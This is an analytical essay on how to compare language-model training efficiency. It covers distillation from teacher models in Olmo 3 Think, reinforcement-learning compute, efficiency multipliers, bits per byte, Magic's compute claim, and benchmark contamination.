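Olmo 3 Think roughly matched Qwen 3 32B with a sixth of the training tokens, but Qwen 3 32B also contributed to Olmo's later training. It supplied the preferred answers in one stage and scored some answers in the next.

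Olmo arguably owes part of its efficiency to the teacher models that generated some of its training text. A teacher's solutions are a selection from what it learned over its own pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the student gets that selection in a few billion tokens. Without it, the student would have needed more text, or a long reinforcement learning run of its own, to reach the same score. On this argument, the sixfold ratio compares the training needed to copy a skill with that needed to learn it first-hand.

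The scores at each stage bear this out up to a point.

| Test | After example solutions | After preference training | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |

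Fine-tuning on 45 billion tokens, mostly traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, was enough to match Qwen 3 32B on MATH and come within 5 points of it on AIME 2025. Ettinger and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model, without example solutions. Its score levelled off at about 50% on the AIME competitions, while the 7-billion Think model, which was trained on the examples, scored 64.6% and 71.6% on the two editions. The base model's midtraining data included thinking traces, so even the 50% score depends partly on teacher models.

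A developer could reply that training on other models' output is legitimate, since those models already exist and the developer pays only to train on what they generate. The token count of a medical web page also leaves out the years that physicians spent in training. Rivals use generated text too. Ettinger and colleagues think that Alibaba's distillation from its largest model is the main reason the small Qwen 3 models beat Olmo 3 Think 7B on knowledge. (That can't be the whole explanation if the distillation happened in post-training, because the Qwen 3 8B base model already had a large lead.) Niklaus and colleagues list Qwen 3 among the models with hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining, so its 36 trillion tokens aren't all human text either.

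Adding the teachers' tokens to the student's wouldn't give a better count, because it would count the same web pages several times and assign to one student all the training tokens of teachers that thousands of projects share. Olmo 3 Think trained on 5.7 trillion tokens of its own. Its teachers include QwQ-32B, which Alibaba built on Qwen 2.5 (up to 18 trillion tokens), R1, which DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3 (14.8 trillion), and Qwen 3 (36 trillion). Including them would bring Olmo 3 Think's total to about 75 trillion, roughly twice Qwen 3's.

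The reply is right if the question is what it takes to catch up with a model that others can already query. If the question is how much a recipe learns from each token, traces from another model make the recipe look more efficient than it is, by an amount nobody has measured. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so it can't count on the same saving.

Training directly on another model's solutions also eventually stops helping. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter development model that had finished fine-tuning and trained it further on Qwen 3 32B's solutions, and its average over ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used the same solutions as the preferred answers in preference pairs, with a much weaker model's attempts as the rejected answers, the average rose to 72.9.

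### Tokens from practice

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at problems. Anyone can estimate how many tokens this took for Olmo 3, which made eight attempts at each of 128 prompts per step, with an average of 14,628 tokens per attempt.

- 750 steps (the first release): 750 × 128 × 8 × 14,628 ≈ 11 billion tokens
- 2,300 steps (Olmo 3.1 Think): 2,300 × 128 × 8 × 14,628 ≈ 34 billion tokens

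The true number is higher because the system throws away any prompt on which all eight attempts get the same score and replaces it with another.

Even so, 34 billion tokens is about 0.6% of the pretraining count. The last 23 billion raised the model's score on AIME 2025 by 5.6 points and on IFBench by 20.5, but lowered its score on a test of general chat by 5. Ettinger and colleagues stopped there because they lacked computing time, while the scores were still rising.

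Reinforcement learning takes far more compute per token than pretraining. The extra 1,550 steps of reinforcement learning took about 113,000 chip-hours, or 4.9 hours per million tokens, about 27 times the 0.18 hours per million that pretraining took. The difference arises because the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time. Of the 224 chips in the run, 160 only generated text, and the 64 that updated the weights were idle three quarters of the time. So a model with a modest token count may have used a large amount of compute for reinforcement learning that the count doesn't reflect. The count also leaves out the compute behind a teacher's traces, since DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning before Olmo 3 learned from them.

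The late stages also depend on each other. The Solar Open team designed its midtraining traces so that reinforcement learning could later recombine the reasoning patterns in them. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning works better if the model first trains on its own solutions, provided they take varied approaches. After reinforcement learning, 57% of that model's sampled solutions combined more than one approach, up from 23% before. The added training text came from the model itself rather than an outside teacher, but its tokens are still not counted in any pretraining total.

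The usual count of 10 trillion tokens for Snowball also leaves out a lot of later work. According to Feuer, the released version descends from 14 post-trained models, which the team picked from more than 100 candidates and linked by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference training and merging.

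## What comparison can isolate training efficiency?

When a model reaches a score after a given number of training tokens, that number was enough for its recipe and data. A model trained on more tokens may not have needed all of them, because it may have reached the same score long before its run ended. The token counts also don't show what caused the difference, which could be the data, the architecture, the optimiser, the model's size or the later stages of training.

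In *open-sci-ref 0.01*, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) released small reference models for comparing corpora. One, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 66% on eleven tests after training on 1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC-HQ, a partly synthetic web corpus from Nvidia. SmolLM2-1.7B, a Hugging Face model of the same size, also averaged 66% after 11 trillion tokens. The team credits the strong corpus for this elevenfold reduction in tokens. But the comparison includes only SmolLM2's final score, and its average may have been almost as high after 3 trillion tokens.

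In the same release, the team's model scored 55% after training for 300 billion tokens on FineWeb-Edu and 56% after 1 trillion. If a new model scored 55% after 300 billion tokens, someone who knew only about the longer run might credit it with a threefold gain in efficiency, although the old recipe does equally well with 300 billion. SmolLM2 also trained on mathematics and code. MMLU is the only one of the eleven tests that covers either, and it does so in only a few of its subjects, so part of SmolLM2's 11 trillion tokens went into skills that the average barely measures.

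### The efficiency multiplier

The efficiency multiplier makes the comparison exact:

multiplier at a given score = tokens the reference recipe needs ÷ tokens the new recipe needs

A multiplier of 2 means the new recipe reaches the score with half the tokens the reference recipe needs. The reference recipe's token count is harder to get, because it requires that recipe's scores at several token counts. Nezhurina and colleagues published just enough data for a rough estimate. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu for 300 billion and for 1 trillion tokens, and on the DataComp-LM corpus for 1 trillion, with the same architecture and training procedure.

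On HellaSwag, increasing training on FineWeb-Edu from 300 billion to 1 trillion tokens (3.3 times as many) added 4 points. The DataComp-LM model, also trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored another 3 points higher. If each 3.3-fold increase adds 4 points, matching that score would take 3.3^(3/4) ≈ 2.5 times as many FineWeb-Edu tokens, or 2.5 trillion. The DataComp-LM model's multiplier relative to FineWeb-Edu is therefore 2.5.

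| Test | FineWeb-Edu, 300 billion tokens | FineWeb-Edu, 1 trillion | DataComp-LM, 1 trillion | Multiplier for DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 52 | 54 | 68 | about 4,600 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 63 | 67 | 70 | 2.5 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 61 | 63 | 64 | 1.8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 75 | 76 | 76 | 1.0 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 76 | 81 | 79 | 0.6 |
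| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 44 | 47 | 44 | 0.3 |

Every row compares the same models, yet the multiplier ranges from 0.3 to 4,600. The 4,600 is not credible, because FineWeb-Edu's score on LAMBADA barely rises with more tokens and the extrapolation therefore reaches thousands of trillions of tokens. LAMBADA takes its passages from novels, and a corpus of educational pages probably contains too little storytelling to close the gap at any size. The smaller multipliers are uncertain too. The published scores are rounded to whole points, and this rounding alone means the HellaSwag multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5.

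Averaging over tests doesn't remove the difficulty. At 1 trillion tokens, the Nemotron model leads the DataComp-LM model by 66% to 57%, but most of that lead comes from two multiple-choice tests. The DataComp-LM model scores 24% on MMLU and 19% on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing would give, while the Nemotron model scores 50% and 62%. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the MMLU gap to instruction-like samples in Nemotron-CC-HQ, which teach a model to handle multiple-choice questions. Without the two tests, the Nemotron model leads by 68% to 65%. A multiplier computed from the full average would mostly measure whether the model had learned the multiple-choice format.

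### Checkpoints from the middle of a run

Anyone can test the checkpoints saved during an open model's training, but using their scores as the reference understates what the same recipe could achieve with that many tokens. The learning rate is still high mid-run, so each update overshoots slightly, and the weights settle only when developers lower the rate near the end. Nezhurina and colleagues held the rate constant, then lowered it to zero over the last 20% of training. In their 300-billion-token runs, scores turned sharply upwards at 240 billion tokens, when the rate began to fall. In a 1-trillion-token run, the checkpoint at 300 billion tokens comes before the rate is lowered, so it should score below a finished 300-billion-token run.

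Comparing against checkpoints instead of a finished run can change a multiplier a lot. Suppose a reference recipe scores 60% in a finished run of 300 billion tokens, but a longer run of 1 trillion doesn't reach 60% until cooling starts at 800 billion. A new recipe that reaches 60% with 150 billion tokens has a multiplier of 2 against the finished run and 5.3 against the longer run's checkpoints.

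Nezhurina and colleagues point out that when a run uses a constant learning rate, researchers can approximate a shorter finished run by starting from any checkpoint and lowering the rate from there. Lowering it over 60 billion tokens from the 240-billion-token checkpoint approximates a finished run of 300 billion, and lowering it over 120 billion from the 480-billion-token checkpoint approximates one of 600 billion. The two branches use only 180 billion tokens, or 18% of the main run, and add two points to the reference curve. This works less well for runs in which the rate falls gradually from early on, because every checkpoint already depends on the planned length.

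### More tokens, fewer operations

Separate finished runs avoid the cooling problem. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle, 2026), a study from the AI company Nous Research, includes a series of four such runs, all using a 3-billion-parameter model and the same corpus. It compares ordinary training with a method that feeds the model text in bundles. For the first 30% of steps, the method averages each group of six neighbouring tokens into a single input, and the model predicts the next six tokens as an unordered set. Each of these steps covers six times as much text for the same number of operations. The remaining 70% of steps use ordinary training.

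| Run | Tokens (billions) | Chip-hours | Loss | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42 | 247 | 2.808 | 57.6 | 31.9 | 31.2 |
| Ordinary | 75 | 443 | 2.677 | 62.3 | 34.9 | 32.7 |
| Ordinary | 105 | 622 | 2.640 | 63.9 | 36.8 | 33.3 |
| Bundled | 105 | 247 | 2.676 | 62.4 | 36.0 | 32.8 |

The bundled run used 105 billion tokens to reach the same loss as the ordinary run of 75 billion tokens. Its token multiplier is 75 ÷ 105, or 0.71, so it was less efficient per token. Its compute multiplier is 1.8, because it took 20,000 steps and the ordinary run took 36,000. On ARC-Challenge, interpolating between the ordinary runs gives a token multiplier of about 0.87 and a compute multiplier of about 2.2.

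The pattern held in a larger test, on a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion active parameters. Ordinary training used 1.05 trillion tokens and 12,311 chip-hours. Bundled training used 2 trillion tokens and 4,768 chip-hours, and finished with a slightly lower loss. Comparing only token counts would make bundled training look wasteful, even though ordinary training took 2.6 times as many chip-hours. The usual formula for operations, six times the active parameters times the number of tokens, overstates the compute of the bundled run almost fivefold, because most of the text went through the model in groups of sixteen.

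### Bits per byte

Peng and colleagues could compare losses directly because all their runs used one tokenizer. Between laboratories this usually isn't possible. A compact tokenizer packs more text into each token, which makes each one harder to predict, so a model can have a higher loss per token and still be the better predictor. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, proposed a correction for this, and the most common one is to divide by bytes:

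bits per byte = loss per token ÷ 0.693 ÷ average bytes per token

Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts the loss into bits. For plain English one character is about one byte, so Meta's measurements of its two tokenizers (3.17 and 3.94 characters per token) can serve for an example with invented losses:

- A model with the Llama 2 tokenizer has a loss of 1.80. That is 2.60 bits per token, and 2.60 ÷ 3.17 = 0.82 bits per byte.
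- A model with the Llama 3 tokenizer has a loss of 2.10. That is 3.03 bits per token, and 3.03 ÷ 3.94 = 0.77 bits per byte.

The second model looks 17% worse per token but is 6% better per byte. Bits per byte also measures how far a model could compress text. With a suitable coding program, a model at 0.77 bits per byte could compress a megabyte of this text to about 96 kilobytes.

Marin used bits per byte to choose its tokenizer, and found that Llama 3's beat those of Llama 2 and GPT-NeoX. In Taylor and McCoy's normalised comparison, Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model, did much worse than models with far fewer active parameters. But bits per byte corrects only for the tokenizer. It still depends heavily on the text, so scores are comparable only when both models are evaluated on the same documents.

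### Magic's fiftyfold claim

In September 2026, the coding-model company Magic used this measure to claim that its pretraining recipe had matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times fewer operations. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes runs at roughly 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOPs with one recipe. Magic measured each run's prediction error on held-out text, fitted a scaling law to the results, and used the curve to estimate how much compute the recipe would need to match each rival's error.

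| Held-out text | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs) | Magic (1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs) | Magic (1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs) | Compute multiplier over V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45 |
| Computer science papers | 0.437 | 0.425 | 0.400 | 120 |
| Engineering papers | 0.403 | 0.405 | 0.383 | 48 |
| Physics papers | 0.422 | 0.431 | 0.406 | 29 |
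| Mathematics papers | 0.354 | 0.367 | 0.342 | 21 |
| Worked solutions to mathematical problems | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127 |

The middle columns are in bits per byte, where lower is better. On private code, Magic's third run tied DeepSeek's model. The raw ratio of operations is 61, and the fitted curve gives a more cautious 48.

Magic took more care over its test data than most developers do. The test code came from its own codebase and from private codebases it acquired from other startups, with any copied open-source code removed. For research text, it chose recent papers with few citations. It dropped every document that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data or was too similar overall. Programs that extract text from PDFs and web pages leave characteristic traces, such as particular line breaks or garbled symbols, and a model trained on one program's output learns to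 predict them. Magic therefore used a different extraction program for the test documents than for its training data. To check the results for rival open models, it ran them in two inference programs, found faults in some set-ups, and had the hosting company Fireworks verify the results in a third.

Magic couldn't remove the test documents from its rivals' training data, but any overlap would help the rivals. The worked solutions are a less neutral test because another model, Kimi K3, wrote them, and a developer that trains on text in a similar style would have an advantage. This may partly explain why the multipliers on that test range from 15 against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra to 127 against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

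Large multipliers correspond to small differences in error. Between Magic's two largest runs, ten times the compute lowered the error on private code by only 0.008 bits per byte. Because the curve is so flat, a measurement error of 0.002 bits per byte, or 1%, changes the multiplier by a factor of about 1.8. If the curve continues as fitted, a Magic model with as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have an error about 6% lower than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Measurement error can't reduce a multiplier of 48 to 1, but it could easily change it to 30 or 80.

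Magic's claimed advantage over DeepSeek probably owes little to DeepSeek's choice to put 670 tokens into each active parameter, which made its model cheap to serve but did not minimize training compute. By the Chinchilla formula, a larger model trained on fewer tokens would have saved DeepSeek only about a fifth of its operations, though Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to dense models. The advantage shrinks more when Magic is compared with newer models. Its multiplier over Kimi K2 on private code is 31, but it estimates that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark are 2.5 and 3.3 times as compute-efficient as K2, so its multipliers over those two would be roughly 12 and 9.

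Magic also tested factual knowledge in 167 domains. It didn't try to remove key papers and manuals from its training data, since they belong in any training corpus. Instead, it wrote these tests after the run had started and had another company's model reword or summarise the documents, so that verbatim memory would count for less. In Magic's high-priority domains, such as software engineering and AI research, its recipe was generally more efficient than that of the best open model for each test. In low-priority areas (local news, law, general world knowledge), some multipliers fell below 1, meaning the rival's recipe was more efficient. The results appear only in a chart, so the exact multipliers are unclear. Rewording also didn't always work, as Magic found that Nemotron still predicted particular numbers and phrases in health documents suspiciously well.

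All of this is a company's test of its own model, and it measures compute. Magic published the operations for its runs but neither the token counts nor the model sizes. A run of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs could be 5 billion active parameters on 5.3 trillion tokens, or 20 billion on 1.3 trillion. The claim therefore says nothing about how few tokens are enough. Nor does it show what produced the gain, which Magic attributes to tens of changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data. The figure of 50 also leaves out the cost of finding the recipe. Magic lists three runs from its earlier generations that together took 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, two thirds of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total. (DeepSeek's figure leaves out its development runs too.)

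### Leaked questions and familiar tests

Private test data matter because the web contains a lot of benchmark material. Web crawls contain up to 40% of the SQuAD reading test, for example. A model that has memorised leaked answers gets an inflated score, and where scores rise slowly with training tokens, a small inflation is equivalent to many extra tokens. If a model can solve 60% of a test without memorisation and has memorised the answers to 5% of the questions, it will score about 62%. In the ordinary runs of Peng and colleagues, 2 points on HellaSwag near the top of the series correspond to about 1.5 times as many tokens. A leak of 5% of the questions could thus produce a spurious multiplier of 1.5.

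Developers of open-checkpoint models search their training data for benchmark questions before training. Marin looked for 13-word matches, and Ettinger and colleagues ran a similar search for Olmo 3, whose midtraining sources were the most likely to contain such questions. Held warns that even a dataset's "train" portion may contain the test questions of an existing benchmark. When the data is open, outsiders can repeat the search with a stricter rule that also catches paraphrases. They can't do this for an open-weight rival whose data isn't public, so a comparison usually includes only one model whose level of contamination is known.

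Another approach is to write new questions. In 2024 the data company Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, about a thousand word problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of open models scored noticeably lower on the new problems than on the old ones, while the strongest models did about equally well on both. The comparison was useful evidence against particular models then, but leading models now solve nearly all problems of this kind, so the test can no longer separate them. Magic used a private set of 400 competition problems after it found signs that some other companies' models had seen the public AIME problems.

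Even a clean test becomes less reliable once a developer uses it to guide development, as the wider gaps between Olmo 3 and Qwen 2.5 on held-out tests suggested. Marin weights its data groups with a regression that directly targets benchmark scores, so the gain is probably smaller on other tests. Magic tried to limit this problem by writing each set of knowledge tests once per model generation. A multiplier from tests that neither developer used during development would be the most trustworthy, but few published comparisons include one.

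### What each design holds fixed

A cleaner way to attribute a gain is to change one ingredient and keep the rest. The available designs differ in what they keep.

DataComp-LM uses the same training recipe for every dataset. Entrants submit a dataset, and the organisers' code trains a standard model on it at one of several sizes, from 412 million to 7 billion parameters, each with a fixed number of training tokens. Any difference in score between models of the same size then comes from the data. However, a recipe tuned on one corpus may suit that corpus better than others.

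Nezhurina and colleagues' results show that a corpus's measured advantage can depend on the training recipe. Hugging Face had earlier trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each of FineWeb-Edu and C4, an older web corpus. FineWeb-Edu scored 54.1% on an average of eight tests, and C4 scored 50.6%. Nezhurina and colleagues trained models of the same size on 300 billion tokens of each corpus, with different and more carefully tuned settings, and the scores were 54.9% for FineWeb-Edu and 54.8% for C4. The better settings raised the C4 score by about 4 points despite 14% fewer tokens. Under the first recipe, it looks as if C4 would need many more tokens to match FineWeb-Edu, but under the second it looks as if it would need no more. Crossed experiments such as Patel and Han's, which try several recipes on several corpora, can detect this kind of interaction.

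Open-sci-ref covers eight corpora, four model sizes from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and up to three token budgets. At 300 billion tokens, the ranking of the best corpora was the same at every model size, with Nemotron-CC-HQ first and the DataComp-LM corpus and FineWeb-Edu behind it. The gaps between corpora grew with model size. This seems at odds with the idea that data quality matters less for large models, although 1.7 billion parameters is still small.

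The reference models also help to judge outside models. EuroLLM-1.7B trained on 4 trillion tokens, at least half of them English, with FineWeb-Edu as a core part. The reference model of the same size equalled or beat it on nine of the eleven tests after training on only 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, about one-thirteenth as many. EuroLLM's training on other languages is unlikely to fully explain this result, because a reference model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ, which is mostly English, also did better on a translated MMLU in several languages that EuroLLM had trained on. Since EuroLLM differs in both data and recipe, the comparison shows that its training was inefficient but not why.

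BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, limits the amount of training text to 100 million words in its main track and 10 million in a smaller one, which is on the scale of what a child hears while growing up. Because the limit is in words, switching tokenizers doesn't let entrants use more text. They can choose any architecture and train on the text as many times as they like. BabyLM therefore tests how much a model can learn from each unique word, regardless of the number of training tokens or operations. A method that wins by repeating a small corpus fifty times may be useless to a developer with 20 trillion tokens to train on.

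Alongside its ordinary ranking of post-trained models, Marin's project publishes one adjusted for the operations each model used in training. Snowball has the best average position in the adjusted ranking, 5.18, against 8.29 for gpt-oss-20b, but its lead over the second-best model isn't statistically significant. Feuer calls the science behind such adjustments immature. OpenAI also hasn't published a token count for gpt-oss, so the adjustment for that model can be no better than the estimate used. This method can rank existing models from many developers, which controlled experiments can't do, but it can't separate the effect of a better corpus from that of a better architecture.

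### Prediction error without a token count

For closed models, none of these designs is available to outsiders. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their base models by prediction error instead, and published OpenAI's own figures in November. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that OpenAI computed it on held-out code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists three of the values:

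| OpenAI base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

Readers can understand this table without a token count, a parameter count or a benchmark, but for the same reason it doesn't show efficiency. The later model may be better because OpenAI found a better recipe or because it used far more compute. Raschka would have liked to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis. With even three or four such points, outsiders could draw a curve like Magic's and calculate multipliers between generations.

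The figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI switched to a more compact tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the chart may not correct for the change. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code, so improvement on code may overstate general improvement. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested that objection on open-weight models, using text published after all of them had finished training. The models' errors on code, web pages and miscellaneous text correlated strongly, and the choice of text hardly changed the results. That weakens the objection, although OpenAI's models could behave differently.

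Prediction error also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Kaplan considers it useful in research for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values, although OpenAI's assistants improved enormously in the almost three years between them. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's error and its release date. Given two equally good base models, the model released a year later was predicted to score 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that gain (95% interval 35 to 75%) came without any improvement in the base model.

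Olmo 3 Think's near-tie with Qwen 3 32B could be partly due to Olmo's later release, which may have given it better post-training methods and better teacher models. Outsiders can't check this by comparing the two base models in bits per byte, because they don't have Qwen's.
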